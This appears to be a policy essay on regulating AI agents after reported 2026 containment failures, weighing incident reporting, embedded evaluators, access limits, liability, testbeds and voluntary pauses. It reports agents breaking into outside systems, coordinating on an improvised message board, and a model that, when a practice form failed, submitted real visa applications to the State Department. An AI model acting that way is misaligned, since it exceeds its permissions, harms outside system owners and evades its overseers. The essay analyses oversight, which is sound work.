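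The government still has to be able to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. If nobody can measure how often a monitor misses harm, a private regulator can attract customers by being cheap and lenient, and officials may not notice until after an accident. Hadfield and Clark allow outcomes based on principles as well as on numbers, but a standard such as "reasonably low" would bring back the uncertainty that surrounds "effective" oversight in Europe. They accept that the model won't suit every case. It seems better suited to fraud in bank transactions, where the losses eventually appear in the accounts, than to rare escapes by very capable agents. Clark works for a company that the system would regulate, though the proposal would place new duties on that company.

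### Weak tools and compliance on paper

Critics of mandates argue that a deadline makes companies install whatever is available and then stop improving it. The railroad case is good evidence for this. A more advanced form of train control would have tracked every train continuously, increased capacity and saved fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service, no American railroad was installing it in 2018, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadline. The mandate made the railway safer, but it probably also made railroads less likely to adopt the more advanced system.

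The same could easily happen with agents. In the test that Hyrax described, an automated classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did. A law passed a year or two earlier might well have required a person to approve every risky command, since that was the obvious safeguard, and developers would then have had to keep using the less effective method.

Car emissions rules show that a mandate doesn't have to lock in a weak tool. The first catalysts did not control nitrogen oxides, but tighter limits in 1981 led carmakers to adopt a better kind. The limits then stayed almost unchanged until the 1990s, and patenting in emission controls fell during the 1980s. Lee and colleagues suspect that weaker regulatory pressure was partly responsible. Legislators can avoid locking in a weak tool by setting a target that gets stricter on a published schedule, but only if they have a numerical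 measure on which to base it.

Companies can also have a safeguard without using it. After a train crash in Spain killed 79 people in 2013, investigators found that staff had switched off a malfunctioning train control system. In Germany, staff switched one off so that a train could make up time, which may have contributed to a collision in 2016. American drivers tampered with early emission controls because these made their cars run badly. All of these people had a practical reason to disable the safeguard, and so would a bank employee whose monitor halts 10,000 legitimate cases a day.

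Inspecting documents wouldn't reveal this, since the monitor would still appear on the bank's list of controls. An inspector would have to submit a fake client with a harmful instruction hidden in its paperwork, without warning the bank, and see whether anyone stopped the agent. Regulators do something similar when they test cars taken from ordinary owners. The test would detect a monitor that someone had switched off, and it would cost little compared with most of the research in this field.

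## What can governments do before the tools are ready?

Some safeguards depend more on people, records and contracts than on new technology. A government can send in inspectors, refuse to buy carelessly built products, or require companies to report accidents and pay for the damage they cause. These measures don't confine an agent, but they can push companies to use the tools they already have and can help researchers find where those tools fail.

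### Reporting incidents

A reporting law has to define an incident, set a deadline, and give some agency the power to demand records and question staff. The closest the US has to an official definition comes from ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published on 16 October for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. A near-miss falls short of that but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

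"Uninstructed" leaves out prompt injection, because the agencies treat an attacker's text as an instruction. If hidden text made the bank's agent email a client's file to a stranger, that would count as an ordinary security breach. The word could also cause arguments about the breaches of 2026, because Anthropic had told its models to break into a target it described as simulated, and a lawyer could claim that the models did as instructed. A law would be clearer if it covered any agent that entered a real outside system without the system owner's permission.

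A duty to report near-misses might have helped most in 2026. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A reporting duty would have forced someone to decide how serious the agents' behavior was. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, so an earlier report might have prompted an earlier search.

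Such a duty would have been less useful in another case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. It filed one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Anthropic told the department in October. Catching and investigating the first application might have prevented the rest, but a reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware would not have helped.

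Legal powers to investigate would have changed more, because an agency could have used them to examine the agents' later move into OpenAI's own systems, which no independent body has investigated.

The main drawback is the volume of reports. If fifty companies each filed two near-misses a week, the agency would receive 5,200 a year. At four hours each, that is work for about twelve full-time investigators. A government can afford their salaries, but it may struggle to find that many people who can read an agent's trace. Companies might also discourage staff from writing down their suspicions.

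The Trump administration has moved towards compulsory reporting without passing a law. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the visa applications by calling disclosure a national security obligation, but Aydogan notes that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later the force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

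Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). In mid-November Michael was still working out the protocols with companies.

### Seeing inside the companies

Most of the known breaches of 2026 began in companies' own tests, and some involved models that nobody outside the company could use. A government that looks only at products on sale will miss such breaches. It could require developers to report which unreleased models they are running, what those models can access, and how much of the company's own research they carry out. Companies already have this information, so reporting it would require no new tools.

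Such a register would have shown officials that OpenAI was running a large hacking evaluation with an unreleased model and no chain-of-thought monitoring, and they could have asked why. The register wouldn't have stopped the July attack by itself.

The main drawback of a register is the risk of leaks, because a list of unreleased models is valuable to spies. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that in October the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. The agency holding the register would need very good security.

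Protecting whistleblowers is cheaper and puts fewer secrets in one place. Connecticut has adopted such protections, along with internal channels for reporting risks, according to *United States*, a summary of the new state rules (Tam, 2026).

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's staff and systems, go further than a register. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan in which they check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026).

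Six people each reading twenty transcripts a day would need nearly five years to read the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. But Anthropic found its breaches within a day once it looked, and an evaluator who had asked for that search in May could have found the April breaches about two months earlier. Evaluators could also have noticed that most of the runs had no live monitor.

The arrangement at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could presumably end it if the evaluators became inconvenient. A law could prevent that by requiring a regulator's consent before a company removes them. Such a law would also increase demand for evaluators, and there are very few of them. Ten developers with six evaluators each would need sixty people with the skills of METR's staff, and many people with those skills already work for the developers.

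### Access limits and government contracts

Regulators of critical sectors could limit what agents may do there until operators show they can monitor the agents. A bank's agent might read credit files and draft a rejection, but a person would have to send it. An agent at an electricity company might analyse meter readings without being able to switch anything off. Ordinary access permissions can enforce both limits.

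These rules are hard to word. A ban on payments by "agents" gives companies a reason to call their software something else, and a ban on payments without human approval would also cover ordinary payment software that banks have used safely for decades. The larger drawback is that the rules make agents less useful, since a bank that has to approve every email saves much less labour. A limit that expired once the operator passed a test with planted errors would reduce this loss.

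Limits on developers would have done more to prevent the 2026 breaches than limits on permissions inside banks and hospitals. Nobody had given the agents permission to enter the systems they attacked, so permission limits would have prevented none of the breaches. The October practices recommend strict lists of approved network addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. With such a list in place, the model with the broken practice form could not have reached the State Department. The practices also include a warning to organisations that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

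Governments can often impose conditions faster through contracts than through legislation. An agency that buys an AI agent could require complete traces, notice of any incident within a day, and a demonstration that the supplier can stop every running copy within an hour. Private customers may get similar terms, since Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

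A contract would have affected the 2026 breaches only if its terms had covered the supplier's internal testing. A large developer could refuse those terms because even a $100 million contract equals less than 1% of Anthropic's operating expenses last year. The same contract would be very attractive to a start-up that builds agents on a rented model, and laws aimed at frontier developers mostly don't cover such companies. Strict terms will also reduce the number of bidders, and officials could use them to reward political allies.

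### Paying for the damage

Liability makes a company pay for the harm its agent causes but lets it choose its own precautions. In the autumn, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Clayton, also of the administration, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

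By November, however, the administration's task force was leaning towards limiting liability for cybersecurity incidents, a protection lawyers call a safe harbour. At a meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to do this for twelve months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, adds that the officials thought existing enforcement standards might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information.

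The officials had a reasonable point. Suppose the fine for a breach is $50 million, and a company discovers one that has a 30% chance of becoming public even if the company stays silent. Silence costs $15 million on average, while reporting costs the full $50 million. If prompt reporters paid only $10 million, reporting would be cheaper than silence. Without that discount, the government would have to add a penalty of about $117 million for concealment before reporting became the cheaper choice.

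The discount also reduces what companies pay for being careless. A better safe harbour would reduce the regulator's fine but still let victims such as Hugging Face sue to recover their losses. It would also exclude companies that had ignored an earlier warning.

Liability would probably have made little difference before the summer of 2026, because the known damage was small compared with what these companies earn. Victims also can't sue over a breach they don't know about, and two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered learned of it from Anthropic. Liability is weakest for the worst disasters, since no company can pay out more than it owns.

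*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that developers insure each other. Their mutual insurer would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. Each developer would have a financial reason to care about its rivals' precautions, and would understand them better than most officials could. But members might agree to be lenient with one another. Several members could also suffer losses at once, as when similar mistakes in one contractor's test environments affected Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

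### Testbeds and the data for later rules

In a government testbed, companies try new systems under a regulator's supervision. For the bank, the regulator could provide copies of a customer database, a credit bureau and a mail service, then plant forged documents and count how many the agent and its monitor catch. Most of this is ordinary engineering. The main drawbacks are the cost of staff and computing and the risk that customers treat a place in the testbed as official approval.

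AISI's own incident showed that a public testbed isn't automatically safer than a private one. A shared testbed could have spared developers from relying on a contractor's configuration, but one mistake in it would expose everyone who used it.

Incident reports reveal failures that nobody thought to test for in a testbed, but researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them unless companies also say how many runs they made. Anthropic's six breaches are informative because Anthropic also gave that number. A useful report would also include the model, its harness, the monitors that were running, and the times of the first alert and the final stop. With a few hundred such reports, researchers could see how often a monitor raised an alert before the harm occurred, and how long people took to act on it.

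Testbeds can measure how often a monitor catches harms, but only the harms that testers plant. Adding cases from the incident reports would widen the range of harms tested.

Later rules could draw on both. Suppose the reports showed that a typical developer took four hours to stop a model and the best took ten minutes. A legal limit of one hour would then be demanding but clearly possible. Legislators would have to interpret incident counts carefully, because a developer with good monitors will detect and report more incidents than one with none.

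### Gather evidence first, or legislate now?

Partnership on AI's best argument for gathering evidence first is that nobody yet knows how people will use agents or what the effects will be, so detailed rules would rest on guesses. When it published its agenda in September 2025, unreliability and security problems were holding back adoption, and it saw this delay as a chance to prepare.

That chance has been shrinking as agents have improved. Much of the evidence also belongs to companies that have little reason to publish embarrassing failures. Governments may have to compel them to hand it over, so Partnership on AI's argument supports mandatory reporting better than waiting.

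The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, wants legislation immediately. At an event on the summer's containment failures, held with CSIS on 24 August, its managing director for US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". He has called for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate, more visibility into internal deployments, and defined government response capabilities, all before the next major incident (LawAI, 2026).

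His strongest argument is about timing. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and no government can pass a law, hire investigators and agree on a shutdown procedure that quickly. A government that does these things beforehand and never needs them loses some money and some officials' time.

Critics can object that these powers are useless without people able to use them, and that officials could abuse them. The event's panel, which included Arnold, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and Matt Pearl of CSIS, discussed both problems, according to CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. An agency that can order a model shut down could threaten a company that had annoyed the president. That risk is a good reason to limit when such orders can be issued, have courts review them quickly and make them expire. The risk of abuse is a weaker objection to reporting and investigation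 powers, which don't let officials stop anything.

Reporting also has the best political prospects. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House from January. If every Democrat voted for a bill, overriding a presidential veto would take 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. Wiblin sees signs of that much support for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches, but thinks stronger rules would probably have to be weakened to get it.

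### Slowing down, and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but didn't call for an immediate halt. They worried that companies were close to automating AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone can test them.

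Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He warned that within six to twelve months, badly behaved agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

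The companies have already shown that they can slow down without any new technology. The following pauses come from their own announcements:

| Company and period | What stopped | How long | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | None known |
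| OpenAI, from September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards; no date given | None known |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | None known |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training | At least six weeks, to January | METR's embedded researchers, if their access covers it |

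Each company made the decision itself and could reverse it. Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model but not when it trains one, and the developer can use chips freed by a pause for other work. Only Anthropic has seen the schedule with the original November date, so outsiders can't easily confirm how long its delay was.

The training delay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) is the most interesting of these because no safety or security incident triggered it. That detail comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is openly hostile to Amodei's plan and also reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic is spending the time on security and alignment and has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems,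 though that count means little unless we know how serious the problems were.

A training pause doesn't necessarily slow the arrival of new models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November while holding back their successor. Its rival Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

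*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would apply to everyone and cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

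The length of the wait makes a big difference. If a developer finished such a model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of research for about a quarter of the time. With a 90-day wait, the developer could never use its newest model for research, because the next one would be finished before the wait ended. Enforcing either wait requires checking the developer's internal records, which embedded evaluators could do.

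Amodei's plan to slow AI development has critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

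Le Pogam's point about incumbents is a good reason to apply such rules only to the most capable models. A more basic difficulty is that extra time helps only if companies use it to solve the right problems, and nobody has agreed on what result would justify speeding up again.

### Which measures would governments regret least?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, assessed the letter's claims and found real evidence that companies are automating AI research, but much less certainty about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. IFP also finds the word "pacing" vague. In its version of pacing, a government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move people and computing into safety research or wider use of existing AI.

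For the near term, IFP recommends policies that pass five tests. They should focus on serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the feared risks never appear. They should also not disadvantage cautious companies or countries, or create a regulator that people are likely to misuse. IFP wrote these tests for automated AI research, but they work for agents too. The ratings below are judgements.

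| Measure | Aimed at serious harm | Little slowdown in use | Worthwhile if risk is low | Fair to cautious companies | Hard to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | If the threshold is high enough | Yes | Yes | If everyone has to report | Mostly |
| Internal visibility | If limited to the most capable models | Yes | Partly | If everyone has to report | Doubtful, given the secrets involved |
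| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | If compulsory | Mostly |
| Access limits | If the list is short | No | Partly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Liability with a safe harbour | Weak for the largest disasters | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Procurement terms | Depends on the contract | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Testbeds | Depends on what they test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Testbeds and incident reporting are the strongest options. A voluntary pause by one company clearly fails the fairness test, because that company falls behind those that continue. The same pause might pass if a law required it of every leading developer.

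IFP's list of 23 measures includes transparency about automated research, incident reporting, testbeds for AI hardware, and at least $84 million a year for AISI's American counterpart, more than eight times the maximum Congress allowed it in the 2024 budget.

### Relying on the companies

The Trump administration prefers adoption, investment and voluntary commitments. Clayton mainly argues that "the risk of not being first is high", because a country that leads in AI can deal with its dangers better than one that depends on an adversary. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Super Intelligence Force's charter relies mainly on industry to manage risk and calls for better federal responses under existing powers.

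This approach is also faster than legislation. The White House Accord dates from late September, and by 3 December its signatories had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. No statute could have produced auditors within about three months, and companies can revise a voluntary standard as soon as they find a fault in it.

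But a company can abandon a voluntary standard as soon as it becomes expensive. The accord binds only the companies that signed it, and they can choose lenient auditors. Developers knew how to monitor their tests before the summer of 2026 and still didn't do it consistently. Public attention is keeping them careful for now, but it may not last. Voluntary commitments would be more convincing if the government decided in advance what it would do if a company missed a deadline.

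The administration has left some room to change course. At its meeting on 15 October, the task force commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers, led by the venture capitalist David Sacks and drawing on experts who include Nobel laureates. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Stan writes that the task force's members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. The task force has 120 days from that date, when it adopted its charter, so its recommendations are due around 12 February 2027 unless the White House extends its work.
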